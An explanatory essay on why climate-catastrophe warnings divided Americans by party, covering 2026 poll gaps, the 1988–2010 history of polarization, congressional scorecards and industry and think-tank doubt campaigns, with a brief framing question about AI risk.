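# Why climate catastrophe warnings divided Americans by party, and whether AI risk will do the same

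## What is the partisan divide over climate warnings, and how large is it?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, concluded in 2023 that human activities have warmed the planet, mainly through emissions of greenhouse gases such as carbon dioxide. Whether Americans accept that conclusion depends heavily on their party. Most Democrats believe that people are warming the planet and expect serious harm from it. Most Republicans attribute the warming to something else or doubt that it is dangerous. Some AI researchers and executives now warn that their own technology could cause harm on a comparable scale, which raises the question of whether Americans will divide by party over that danger too.

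### Catastrophe warnings and tail risk

A catastrophe warning is a public claim that a danger could do extreme or irreversible harm to society. Many such warnings concern a tail risk, an outcome that is unlikely but so bad that it weighs heavily in a decision. The term refers to the thin ends, or tails, of a probability distribution's graph, where rare and extreme outcomes lie.

Suppose a town has a 50 percent chance of a flood that would cost it 10 units of money and a 2 percent chance of a dam failure that would cost it 1,000. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives an expected loss of 5 units for the flood and 20 for the dam, so the dam deserves more of the town's attention even though it will probably never fail. Halving the chance of dam failure would save 10 units in expectation, twice what the town would save by eliminating the flood risk.

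Some economists, notably Martin Weitzman, have argued for climate action because of the small chance of catastrophe. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman argued that because nobody can set narrow bounds on the possible damage, the small chance of an extreme outcome can outweigh even the discount economists apply to harms far in the future. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that Weitzman's most dramatic result holds only if the probability of extreme outcomes declines slowly as they get worse and people are strongly averse to risk.

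Warnings of this type are hard to check. If engineers warn of a 2 percent risk that a dam will fail and it stands for thirty years, that is roughly what both the engineers and the people who called them alarmists would have expected.

### Gap, polarization and sorting

The partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who give the same answer to a question at a given time. Polarization is the process by which the average views of two groups move apart, so detecting it takes at least two surveys. For example, Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* reports that the gap on whether human activity is the main cause of warming was 20 points in 2001 and 62 in March 2026. Partisan sorting means that views on an issue come to line up with party, whether or not anyone's views become more extreme.

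A hypothetical example shows how much sorting alone can widen the partisan gap. Suppose 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans rate a danger from 0 to 10, and everyone answers either 4 or 6, both near the middle. At first, 55 Democrats and 45 Republicans answer 6, a gap of 10 percentage points. Over the next decade, 20 of the Republicans who answer 6 become Democrats, and 20 of the Democrats who answer 4 become Republicans. Now 75 Democrats and 25 Republicans answer 6, a gap of 50 percentage points, but nobody has changed their mind about the danger and the country as a whole is as worried as before. The average rating has risen only from 5.1 to 5.5 among Democrats and fallen only from 4.9 to 4.5 among Republicans.

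The poll numbers would be the same if nobody had switched party and 40 people had changed their answers instead, with 20 Democrats going from 4 to 6 and 20 Republicans from 6 to 4. Polls that draw a new sample each time can't distinguish party switching from changed answers. To do that, researchers have to interview the same people over several years. It matters a good deal to anyone who issues warnings whether people choose a party that fits their view of the danger or change their view to fit their party.

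### How far apart the parties are

Gallup, the Pew Research Center and YouGov measured climate opinion by party in 2026. Gallup interviewed Americans in March. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) draws on two spring Pew surveys, the main one of 3,524 adults. YouGov's *Environment and Climate Change* (2026) covers a June survey of 1,109 citizens from a volunteer panel, including about 395 Democrats and 309 Republicans. One more figure comes from the Muhlenberg College Institute of Public Opinion's *National Survey on Energy and the Environment Key Findings Report, Fall 2025* (2025).

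| Answer | Pollster | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The news exaggerates the seriousness of global warming | Gallup | 3 | 71 | 68 |
| Warming is due more to human pollution than to natural changes | Gallup | 90 | 28 | 62 |
| Global warming will threaten me or my way of life in my lifetime | Gallup | 68 | 12 | 56 |
| The Earth is warming mostly because of human activity | Kennedy and Pula | 75 | 21 | 54 |
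| The effects of global warming have already begun | Gallup | 82 | 28 | 54 |
| I will see catastrophic impacts of climate change in my lifetime | YouGov | 71 | 21 | 50 |
| Climate change is a very big problem for the country | Kennedy and Pula | 63 | 14 | 49 |
| Climate change is likely to do serious damage to the global economy | YouGov | 86 | 37 | 49 |
| There is solid evidence that temperatures are rising | Muhlenberg College Institute of Public Opinion | 94 | 52 | 42 |
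| The U.S. should take part in international climate efforts | Kennedy and Pula | 92 | 54 | 38 |
| Climate change is likely to cause human extinction | YouGov | 33 | 16 | 17 |

(YouGov's figures for what is "likely" add the rounded shares who answered "very" and "somewhat" likely.)

The partisan gap is usually around 50 points or more on what causes warming, how serious it is and whether it will bring catastrophe. Pew has asked about the cause since 2016, and the gap on that question has never been smaller than 46 points.

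Outright denial of warming accounts for only part of the divide. In Kennedy and Pula's data, 37 percent of Republicans say the Earth is warming through natural patterns, 23 percent say there is no solid evidence of warming, and 19 percent aren't sure. So a majority of Republicans accept that the Earth is warming, which fits the Muhlenberg figure of 52 percent. They differ from Democrats on why it is happening and how much it matters.

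Few people in either party think climate change will end the human race, so the partisan gap on that question can't be large in percentage points. But Democrats are about twice as likely as Republicans to expect extinction. That is close to the ratio for economic damage, where the gap in points is almost three times as wide. The pattern is similar when YouGov asks who will suffer "a large amount" of harm over the next 50 years. For the world as a whole, 64 percent of Democrats and 19 percent of Republicans expect that much harm. For themselves personally, the figures are 23 and 8 percent. The gap shrinks from 45 points to 15 mainly because most Democrats don't expect to be badly hurt either.

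These questions also don't measure tail risk. Someone who sees a 5 percent chance of living through a climate catastrophe would truthfully answer no when YouGov asks whether they will see one, and so would someone who thinks climate change is a hoax. By the reasoning in the dam example, the two should want quite different policies. The polls therefore show that far fewer Republicans than Democrats expect a catastrophe, but not how many Republicans would still pay something to insure against one.

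### Why the size of the gap depends on the question

Part of the variation comes from the choice of answers. Gallup's respondents pick between human pollution and natural changes, and 64 percent of all adults choose pollution. Pew also offers "no solid evidence" and "not sure", and the share choosing human causes falls to 48 percent. The National Center for Science Education's *Acceptance of human-driven climate change remains steady in the U.S. population* reports a 2026 survey by the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership that includes the Associated Press, and the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago. The survey first asked whether climate change is happening. It then asked only the 74 percent who said yes about the cause, and let them answer that human and natural causes contribute about equally. Among these respondents, 68 percent of Democrats and 34 percent of Republicans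 named mostly or entirely human causes, a gap of 34 points, which is little more than half of Gallup's. The first question excluded many of the most doubtful Republicans, and the middle answer attracted Democrats who would have had to choose a single cause in Gallup's poll.

Pollsters also define partisans differently. Pew groups independents who lean toward a party with that party, whereas Gallup reports independents separately. Gallup's Democrats and Republicans are therefore likely to be more committed, which probably widens the party gaps it reports somewhat.

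The framing of the harm may matter even more. Only 12 percent of Republicans tell Gallup that global warming will threaten their way of life. Yet Grist's *Most voters believe climate change threatens the American Dream* reports a spring 2026 poll in which 42 percent of Republicans said a warming climate would hinder their ability to achieve or keep the American Dream over the next 20 years. Data for Progress, a progressive think tank, ran that poll among likely voters, so readers may want to discount it a little. But "hinder" is milder than "threaten", and voters in every party in the poll worried most about climate change raising the cost of living. A Republican who rejects a warning of catastrophe could plausibly accept a claim about insurance premiums.

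A single poll can also mislead. YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful* found that the share of Republicans who thought climate change was likely to seriously damage the global economy fell from 48 percent in May 2025 to 29 percent in December, then rose to 37 percent by June 2026. With about 300 Republicans in a sample, the margin of error is roughly eight points, so the rise could be noise. Chance doesn't easily explain the earlier fall, but YouGov changed the list of disasters it asked about between the May and December polls, which may have affected the answers.

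The partisan gap varies most on policy questions. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), a survey run jointly by climate communication researchers at Yale and George Mason universities, divides registered voters by ideology as well as party, so its gaps between liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans overstate the distance between typical members of the two parties. In April 2026, 84 percent of liberal Democrats and 11 percent of conservative Republicans wanted global warming to be a high priority for the president and Congress, and 93 percent and 31 percent supported moving the whole economy to clean energy by 2050. Support was 94 percent and 56 percent for regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant, and 95 percent and 85 percent for paying farmers to store more carbon in their soil.

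Views also differ within each party. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026), 31 percent of moderate and liberal Republicans blame human activity for warming, compared with 14 percent of conservative Republicans. Age divides Republicans more sharply, with about four in ten of those under 30 blaming human activity, compared with 8 percent of those 65 and older. Among Democrats, age makes no difference, but the share who blame human activity rises with education, from 63 percent of those with a high school diploma or less to 90 percent of those with a postgraduate degree. Among Republicans, it stays at around one in five at every level of education. The gap between the parties is therefore much wider among the highly educated than among the least educated, the opposite of what one would expect if the divide came simply from a lack of information.

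### The rival explanations

Researchers have proposed six main explanations for the divide. Several of them could be true at once.

- Companies and think tanks ran doubt campaigns, organized and funded efforts to make settled findings look uncertain, and these campaigns persuaded Republicans more than Democrats.
- Voters followed elite cues, signals from politicians and other prominent figures about which position a group's members should hold, and the leaders of the two parties sent opposite signals.
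- People form beliefs about risk that fit the values of the groups they identify with, so a warning that seems to indict free enterprise meets resistance from those who prize it.
- Democrats and Republicans began with different prior beliefs, for example about how far to trust scientists, and could therefore draw different conclusions from the same evidence without reasoning badly.
- People who dislike the proposed remedies, such as new taxes and regulations, come to doubt that the problem exists, a tendency called solution aversion.
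- Some respondents give pollsters the answer that shows support for their side and not the one they believe, in which case the real gap is smaller than the polls suggest.

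## How did Americans come to divide by party on climate between 1988 and 2010?

In 1990 Democrats and Republicans told Gallup they were almost equally worried about global warming. Twenty years later they were 41 points apart on whether its effects had begun. This timing helps test explanations for the divide. If voters copied their party's leaders, the leaders should have split first. An explanation based only on values has to account for why the divide was absent in 1990, when liberals and conservatives already disagreed about markets and government.

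### A new problem without a party, 1988 to 1992

Few Americans had heard of global warming before the summer of 1988. That June, during the worst drought in 50 years, NASA climate scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99 percent confident that the recent warming was a real trend, not a chance fluctuation. According to *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980*, a history from the American Institute of Physics, a few outspoken scientists made the public fully aware of the problem that summer, and the scientific discussion soon became entangled with a fight over the cost of regulating greenhouse gases.

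In 1988 the Republican candidate for president, George H. W. Bush, promised to act on climate change. He told an audience in Michigan that anyone who felt powerless against the greenhouse effect was forgetting the "White House effect". In office he was more cautious. Members of his administration opposed a climate treaty in 1989. *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming* (Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser, 2000) recounts that their opposition set off a heated argument in the media about whether warming was happening at all. Bush still signed the United Nations climate treaty at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, after his negotiators had kept binding emission limits out of it. The Senate approved it that October without a roll-call vote.

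The party divide in public worry about environmental problems grew between 1990 and 2010. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber 2013) analyzed Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 that asked people how much they personally worried about six problems, including global warming, air pollution and the loss of rainforests. In 1990 Democrats, independents and Republicans gave virtually the same answers on all six. Guber added the answers into a scale from 0 to 18 and estimated the gap between a liberal Democrat and a conservative Republican who were both otherwise average in age, education, income, race and gender. The gap was 1.0 point in 1990, 2.1 in 2000 and 4.5 in 2010.

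The agreement of 1990 may have been shallow. In 1992, 22 percent of Americans told Gallup that they didn't understand global warming at all, compared with 3 percent in 2010. Many people in the early 1990s probably had no settled view on the issue.

### Kyoto and the autumn of 1997

After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, their leaders joined industry groups and conservative think tanks in attacking climate science. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported a new consensus that human activity was contributing to global warming. Governments responded by planning a conference in Kyoto, Japan, in December 1997 to negotiate binding emissions cuts.

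In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. It urged President Bill Clinton not to sign any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that set emissions limits for rich countries without binding developing countries over the same period. The vote showed that both parties opposed such a treaty. It is sometimes also taken as a sign that they still agreed about climate change, but senators could vote yes whether they thought warming was a grave danger or a fiction. Clinton's administration later signed the Kyoto Protocol but never submitted it to the Senate.

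Clinton began a campaign for the treaty on October 6 with a televised White House conference. Krosnick and colleagues had just finished interviewing a random national sample of 688 adults by telephone. They asked a new sample of 725 the same questions between late December and February, after the campaign had ended. By their count, newspaper stories on global warming rose from 214 in July through September to 519 in October through December, and television stories rose from 12 to 224.

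National opinion barely moved. The share of people who thought the world had probably been warming rose from 77 to 79 percent, and the share who expected future warming if nobody acted rose from 74 to 75 percent. The changes were different among people who called themselves strong Democrats or strong Republicans.

| Answer | Strong Democrats, before and after (%) | Strong Republicans, before and after (%) | Gap, before and after (points) |
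|---|---|---|---|
| Warming has probably been happening | 73, 87 | 68, 69 | 5, 18 |
| The world will get warmer in future | 75, 77 | 66, 55 | 9, 22 |
| Government should limit air pollution by U.S. businesses | 88, 94 | 84, 80 | 4, 14 |
| Countries that receive U.S. aid should have to cut pollution | 74, 84 | 67, 70 | 7, 14 |

Krosnick and colleagues concluded that people took their cues from the politicians they trusted. Clinton and his vice president, Al Gore, had championed the cause while prominent Republicans voiced doubt, so each side's voters moved toward their own leaders. But the two sides did not move equally on each question. The gap over whether the world had been warming widened because Democrats moved, while the gap over future warming widened because Republicans did. The estimates are also imprecise. If each sample included 100 strong Republicans, the margin of error on their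 answers would be nine or ten points, and the two samples contained different people. The widening on all four questions is better evidence than the change on any one, but the same respondents answered them all, so the four results are not independent.

The split may not have reached ordinary party members, or may not have lasted. Guber reports that 46 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans told Gallup in 1998 that the effects of global warming had already begun. Gallup's question differed from the one about past temperatures, so the two surveys don't contradict each other. But climate dropped out of the news after Kyoto, and without a fight between leaders to follow, some partisans may have moved back toward agreement.

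### The gap opens, 2001 to 2010

Climate was a minor issue in the 2000 presidential race. In the one debate where it came up, Gore called for urgent action and George W. Bush questioned the evidence, although Bush had promised to regulate carbon dioxide from power plants. In March 2001 he dropped that promise and rejected the Kyoto Protocol.

*The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011) traces public opinion over the next decade using ten annual Gallup polls, the first conducted that same month. Each poll surveyed between 1,000 and 1,060 adults by telephone. The table shows the percentage in each party who said that the effects of global warming had already begun, alongside some events from the year before each poll.

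| March | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap (points) | Since the previous March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 60 | 49 | 11 | Bush defeats Gore |
| 2002 | 57 | 47 | 10 | September 11 attacks |
| 2003 | 60 | 42 | 18 | Republicans win back the Senate |
| 2004 | 57 | 42 | 15 | Senate rejects the first McCain-Lieberman bill |
| 2005 | 64 | 41 | 22 | Bush wins re-election |
| 2006 | 70 | 45 | 25 | Senate rejects the second McCain-Lieberman bill; Hurricane Katrina |
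| 2007 | 70 | 46 | 24 | Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* opens |
| 2008 | 76 | 42 | 33 | Gore and the Intergovernmental Panel share the Nobel Peace Prize |
| 2009 | 68 | 32 | 36 | Financial crisis; Barack Obama defeats John McCain |
| 2010 | 70 | 29 | 41 | House passes the Waxman-Markey bill; the Tea Party grows |

(Gaps come from the unrounded shares.)

The gap almost quadrupled, though the national average again changed little, from 54 percent in 2001 to 50 percent in 2010. Until 2008 most of the widening came from Democrats, whose share rose by 15 points while the Republican share fell by 7. Over the next two years the Republican share fell by 13 points and the Democratic share by 6. Republican doubt alone therefore leaves much of the widening before 2008 unexplained.

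McCright and Dunlap also used logistic regression to test whether party mattered more each year after controlling for ideology, education, income, age, race, gender, religious attendance and sympathy with the environmental movement. The effect of party grew over the decade on all four questions, which covered whether the effects of warming had begun, whether people were the main cause, how much respondents worried and whether warming threatened their way of life. On the question in the table, their coefficients imply that a Democrat's odds of answering yes were about 1.2 times those of an otherwise similar Republican in 2001 and four to five times in 2010.

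The steepest fall in Republican belief in global warming, in 2009 and 2010, seems to have come from Republicans changing their minds rather than from believers leaving the party. The polls can't settle this because each drew a new sample, but McCright and Dunlap offer a clue. If moderates who believed in global warming had left, the remaining Republicans should have been more conservative. Instead, people who called themselves Republicans in those years were slightly less conservative than in 2008.

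For much of the 2000s, Republican leaders had not settled on one position on climate, and their voters heard conflicting views. President George W. Bush doubted the case for regulation, while Senator John McCain of Arizona, a nationally famous Republican, joined the Democrat Joe Lieberman in sponsoring a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits under the cap. The bill lost 43 to 55 in the Senate in October 2003, with six Republicans in favor, and a revised version lost 38 to 60 in 2005.

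People often blame Gore's film, released in May 2006, for turning climate into a Democratic cause. Guber thinks Gore's efforts probably drew attention to the issue but also emboldened the opposition, and she dates the open split among leaders to the years after the film. The Gallup figures only partly support this. Democratic belief rose 12 points between March 2004 and March 2006, before the film's general release. Republican belief was 45 percent just before the release and 46 percent ten months after it. Pew found that the share of all Americans who saw solid evidence of warming fell from 77 to 59 percent between the film's release and 2010, mainly because of Republicans. In Gallup's polls, however, most of the Republican decline came after March 2008, so any backlash to the film was slow.

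Some prominent Republicans were still calling for action in 2008. That April, Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, appeared with Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker, in a television advertisement from Gore's climate group, and both said that the country had to deal with climate change. McCain won the Republican nomination on a program that included cutting emissions to 60 percent below their 1990 level by 2050. In an article for Gallup that year, Dunlap wondered whether McCain's greener stance would influence ordinary Republicans.

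By the following March the Republican share had fallen by almost 11 points. McCain's example evidently didn't stop the decline, but other factors may have weakened his influence. The financial crisis dominated the end of the campaign, and his running mate, Sarah Palin, had publicly doubted that people caused warming. After November, the country's most prominent advocate of climate legislation was a Democratic president.

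The House passed its first bill to cap the country's greenhouse gas emissions in June 2009, by 219 votes to 212. The Democrats Henry Waxman and Edward Markey had written it around tradable permits, which McCain had also campaigned on. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats voted against it. The Senate never voted on it. The Tea Party, a conservative protest movement against taxes, spending and federal power, was gaining strength within the Republican Party. Bob Inglis, a South Carolina Republican, had voted against Waxman-Markey but accepted the science and proposed a carbon tax of his own. He lost his 2010 primary runoff by more than two to one, having also angered conservatives by voting for the 2008 bank bailout.

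Other Republicans drew the lesson anyway, or already had. McCright and Dunlap call climate skepticism a litmus test for the party's candidates that year, and cite the journalist Ronald Brownstein's finding that virtually all Republican candidates for Congress expressed some doubt about climate change.

### Congress divided before the public did

The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, has rated members of Congress from 0 to 100 since the early 1970s by how often they sided with it on selected votes. Karol's *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* (2018) found that most members had mixed records in the Congress of 1969 and 1970. Democrats scored higher on average, but many Southern and Western Democrats opposed the League and a fair number of northeastern Republicans supported it. According to Dykstra's *Keeping score on the environment*, House Democrats averaged 54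 in 1980 and House Republicans averaged 37. Gingrich, a Georgia Republican, scored 50 that year, and Gore, a Tennessee Democrat, scored 35. By 2000 the Democratic average was 77 and the Republican average was 17.

In 2000, the parties in the House were 60 points apart on environmental votes, while Guber found only a modest gap in the public's worry. In 2007, the *National Journal* asked members of Congress whether science had proved human-made warming beyond a reasonable doubt. McCright and Dunlap report that 95 percent of the 41 Democrats who replied agreed, as did 13 percent of the 31 Republicans. That gap was 82 points, while the public's gap that year on whether the effects of warming had begun was 24. The question for Congress required more certainty, and the 72 members who replied, out of 535, may not be typical, but the difference is very large.

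The party gap in Congress did not only reflect differences between the places the parties represented. As the South turned Republican, Southerners rose from 16 percent of congressional Republicans in 1971 and 1972 to 45 percent in 2015 and 2016. But Karol found that in states with one senator from each party, the gap between the two was about as wide as the gap across the whole Senate, even though both answered to the same voters. Lueck, Ramos Pastrana and Torrens (2024), in *The rise of environmental polarization in Congress*, found a similar result by comparing seats that a Republican narrowly won with seats that a Democrat narrowly won, where the voters should be much alike. Electing the Republican lowered the seat's score by 39.1 points in the House and 49.7 in the Senate.

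Congress, then, divided by party at least a decade before voters did. Robert Brulle, a sociologist quoted in Inside Climate News' *Partisan Divide in Congress Wider Than Ever on Environmental Issues, Group Says*, argues that congressional votes drive public concern by showing committed party members where their party stands. The order of events fits his account but can't prove it, since the same activists and donors may have influenced both politicians and voters, but politicians more quickly.

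The comparison is also weak because the League chooses which votes to count, so a change in the scores may partly reflect a change in the bills. The scores also measure support for regulation, while the early polls measured worry. Guber cites a 1998 study in which liberals and conservatives worried about environmental problems about equally but differed more over policy. The public may therefore seem to have divided later than Congress partly because the polls and the scores measured different things. I doubt this explains most of the delay, because the public did eventually divide on worry and belief, long after the scores had diverged.

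### Was climate only one issue among many?

Climate may have divided Americans simply because they were sorting by party on many issues in these years. Political scientists call this pattern conflict extension, in which the parties take on new disputes without dropping the old ones and end up opposed on almost everything. In the usual account, activists and officials sort first, and voters learn from them which views go with which party. Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman (2025) argue in *The Political Dynamics of Partisan Polarization* that the voters who polarized did so across whole policy areas rather than issue by issue. Antonio and Brulle (2011), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Politics*, treat the climate split as tied to a broader polarization.

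Guber's data support this view. Between 1990 and 2010 the parties moved apart on all six environmental problems, including toxic waste and drinking water, which had no counterpart to Al Gore or the Kyoto Protocol. Average worry about global warming, air pollution and water pollution also rose and fell almost together from 1989 to 2010, which suggests that something broader than the climate debate was affecting all three.

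Lueck and colleagues suggest why the environment in particular became a partisan issue. Early laws such as the Endangered Species Act of 1973 passed with support from both parties, before it was clear who would bear the costs. The costs fell heavily on landowners, rural areas and industries that depend on natural resources, groups that already leaned Republican. Environmental organizations found Democrats easier to persuade, while their opponents had more success with Republicans, and each party's position hardened. If they are right, a new environmental problem that was expensive to fix would probably have split the parties regardless of what anyone said about the science.

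General partisan sorting doesn't explain why the parties ended up further apart on climate than on nearly any other issue. When Gallup asked Americans in 2010 how much they worried about nearly a dozen national problems, from unemployment and health care to terrorism, the parties differed most over the quality of the environment. Only illegal immigration came close. The gap on global warming, a separate question in the same survey, was wider still. Republican concern about climate also fell too abruptly after 2008 for a slow realignment to explain, and the fall coincided with a recession, a new Democratic president and a bill that would have raised energy prices.

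New issues don't always divide the parties. Karol gives the example of Prohibition, which split both parties internally until repeal in 1933, even though Republicans favored it more on average. Abortion and gun control started out with almost no party difference in Congress. Environmental votes, by contrast, had shown a modest party difference since the League's first scorecard. By the time Hansen testified in 1988, the parties in Congress were already somewhat divided over pollution and land use, and politicians who needed a position on global warming could follow their party's position on those issues.

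## Did industry and think-tank campaigns create the divide?

From 1989, companies and conservative think tanks ran campaigns to cast doubt on global warming, which gave politicians who opposed action plenty of reasons to cite. The review *Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation* describes how lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests later revealed many of the campaigns' plans, budgets and memos, while others leaked. The campaigns are well documented, but the evidence that they account for the gap between Democratic and Republican voters is much weaker.

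### The campaigns in their own documents

The National Association of Manufacturers, a business lobby, founded the Global Climate Coalition in June 1989, a year after James Hansen's Senate testimony. In *Advocating inaction*, Brulle (2022) reconstructed the coalition's history from tax filings, congressional testimony, archives and interviews. Membership grew from 16 organizations to a peak of 79 in 1991. Electric utilities and coal, steel and rail companies made up about 45 percent of members on average. Oil and gas companies made up about 15 percent, but their trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, represented all the major oil companies from the start.

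For most of a decade, the coalition's representatives told Congress that the science was uncertain, that cutting emissions would cost too much, and that no treaty would be fair or useful unless developing countries took part. In 1993 the coalition hired the public relations firm of E. Bruce Harrison, who had developed the industry attack on Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, and paid outside spokespeople to promote its positions in editorials. Brulle could not establish whether it also paid scientists who rejected the consensus.

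In December 1995 the coalition's scientists told it in an internal memo that nearly all of the contrarian scientists' arguments were false. The coalition still joined critics in accusing Ben Santer of deleting references to uncertainty for political reasons. Santer was lead author of the chapter behind the Intergovernmental Panel's finding that year of a human influence on the climate. The accusation did not sway the governments negotiating the treaty, and BP left the coalition in October 1996.

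In 1991, electric utilities ran a smaller and blunter campaign called the Information Council for the Environment. The first strategy listed in DeSmog's *Information Council for the Environment (ICE)* is "Reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". Climate Files' *1991 Information Council for the Environment Test Denial Campaign Plan and Survey*, from an online archive of industry papers that holds the proposal, describes a half-million-dollar trial that could serve as a model for a national effort. The council's survey report recommended targeting older, less-educated men who rarely sought out information, and younger, low-income women who tended to think the problem was real but were open to new ideas.

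Advertisements followed in Fargo, Flagstaff and Bowling Green. One, preserved in Climate Files' *1991 Information Council for the Environment Climate Denial Ad Campaign*, reads "Who told you the earth was warming…Chicken Little?" The radio host Rush Limbaugh read another, telling listeners that Minneapolis had gotten colder.

In April 1998, four months after governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, a team convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted the *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (Walker 1998). The team's listed members came from Exxon, Chevron, the utility Southern Company, and think tanks and advocacy groups such as the Marshall Institute and Americans for Tax Reform. The team defined victory as average citizens and the media recognizing uncertainties in climate science.

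To reach that goal, the team proposed recruiting and training five scientists who were new to the debate, regularly sending opinion columns to newspapers, briefing Congress and writing materials for schools. They also wanted $5 million for a data center to rival the Intergovernmental Panel. The plan leaked the same month, according to Climate Files' *1998 American Petroleum Institute Global Climate Science Communications Team Action Plan*. It is good evidence of the team's intentions but weaker evidence of what anyone paid for.

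The team thought that arguing only about cost made the United States look selfish, and complained that opponents of the treaty had "done little" to build a case on scientific uncertainty. The complaint is odd because the Global Climate Coalition had by then existed for nine years. People raising money have a reason to call the existing effort inadequate, but the complaint also fits the spending record.

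| Campaign | Main backers | Documented money | Main argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Council for the Environment, 1991 | Electric utilities | $0.5 million proposed | Warming is a theory |
| Global Climate Coalition, 1989 to 2002 | Utilities, coal, rail, manufacturing and oil | $8.3 million spent, 1994 to 2001 | The science is uncertain, cuts cost too much, developing countries must join |
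| Global Climate Information Project, 1997 | The Global Climate Coalition and trade associations | $13 million | Kyoto would raise gasoline prices and would not work |
| American Petroleum Institute team's plan, 1998 | Oil companies, a utility and think tanks | $2 million sought through November 1998 | The science does not justify Kyoto |

By far the most expensive of these campaigns argued about cost. Most of the coalition's work on the science seems to have reached members of Congress, treaty negotiators and journalists rather than the general public.

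In a 2002 strategy memo for his party, the Republican pollster Frank Luntz wrote that voters believed scientists had reached no consensus about global warming, and that their views would change if they came to think the matter was settled (quoted in Halperin 2013, *Before Rubio, Before Luntz*). He therefore advised Republicans to keep the lack of certainty at the center of the debate. He also preferred "climate change" to "global warming", which he thought sounded catastrophic.

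CorpWatch's *USA* reports that "global warming" appeared often in President George W. Bush's speeches in 2001 and almost never in 2002. Luntz's memo may have prompted the change, or it may have recorded a preference the White House already had. Luntz later distanced himself from the memo, according to Frontline's *Frank Luntz*.

### What Exxon knew

Exxon's record matters in assigning blame because the company had its own climate researchers. The Center for Climate Change Communication's *America Misled* (2023) concludes from internal documents that Exxon's scientists understood the danger of human-caused warming while the company spent millions of dollars obscuring it. Geoffrey Supran, who studies the oil industry's climate messages, told the Senate Budget Committee that Exxon had decided by 1989 to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect.

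In 2017 Supran and the historian Naomi Oreskes found that ExxonMobil mostly accepted in its research papers and internal documents that people were warming the planet, but mostly stressed doubt in its paid opinion-style advertisements in the *New York Times*. ExxonMobil rejected the study, objecting among other things that Mobil, which ran many of the advertisements, was a separate company until 1999. In 2023 Supran, Oreskes and the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf compared the projections of Exxon's scientists with later temperatures and found that most had been accurate.

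These studies are strong evidence that the company had better information than it gave the public, which is why they matter in lawsuits against oil companies. They are weak evidence about the partisan gap, because publishing in the *New York Times* was an unlikely way to turn Republicans into doubters.

### From donors to books, hearings and news stories

Conservative think tanks kept the doubt campaigns going longer than any single industry coalition could. Brulle traced their money in a widely cited 2014 study of what he calls the climate change counter-movement. According to Drexel University's summary of the data, *Not Just the Koch Brothers*, 140 foundations made 5,299 grants worth $558 million to 91 organizations between 2003 and 2010. The organizations had a combined income of just over $900 million a year.

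The $900 million is the combined annual income of organizations that include the Heritage Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute, and Scientific American's *How Money Changes Climate Debate* points out that they spent much of it on other issues. People often misread the figure as the annual budget of climate denial, and Drexel's press release added to the confusion by calling the groups "climate denial organizations". The foundation grants that Brulle identified came to less than a tenth of the groups' income over the period, and those grants also paid for other work. The head of DonorsTrust, a fund through which donors can give anonymously, said that a large annual grant it made to the American Enterprise Institute had nothing to do with global warming.

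These figures therefore cannot show how much the groups spent on climate. The funding is also hard to trace. According to Climate Social Science Network's *Obstructing action* (2021), 74 percent of contributions to such organizations between 2003 and 2018 came from unidentified sources.

Brulle told Scientific American that think-tank staff turned the money into influence by writing books and opinion columns, testifying to Congress, giving speeches and answering reporters' calls. Kevin Laskowski of the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy said conservative foundations also tended to give unrestricted grants over many years, so the groups could respond quickly to a new bill or treaty.

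One analysis covered 141 English-language books, published between 1972 and 2005, that denied or played down environmental problems. *Disinformation as an obstructionist strategy in climate change mitigation* reports that 130 of them had links to conservative think tanks, meaning that a think tank published the book or the author was affiliated with one. About four in five of the books appeared in or after 1992, the year of the Rio Earth Summit.

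*Climate Change Denial Books and Conservative Think Tanks* (Dunlap and Jacques, 2013) found a similarly strong link to conservative think tanks among 108 books that denied human-caused climate change, though the link was noticeably weaker for the growing number of self-published ones. An affiliation doesn't prove that a think tank paid for a book or shaped its contents, and some authors no doubt held their views before they had an affiliation. But without the think tanks, far fewer of these authors would have had a publisher, a job title and a press office.

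Farrell (2015) mapped 4,556 people with ties to 164 organizations that opposed the climate consensus. He used software to score how closely the organizations' texts resembled news stories and political texts. A high score can mean that journalists and politicians borrowed from the organizations, or that they were all discussing the same event. He also analyzed 40,785 texts that the organizations produced between 1993 and 2013. Organizations with corporate funding were more likely to have written texts meant to polarize the issue, and their themes differed from those of the other groups. This is better evidence of how funding relates to content than of how that content affected readers. *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* similarly compared think tanks' claims with their donors, but gaps in the funding data left only 14 observations.

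Press coverage helped the doubters because reporters who felt obliged to quote both sides could give a handful of dissenting scientists as much space as the large majority who disagreed with them. In a 2004 study of leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found that coverage often gave roughly equal weight to human and natural causes of warming.

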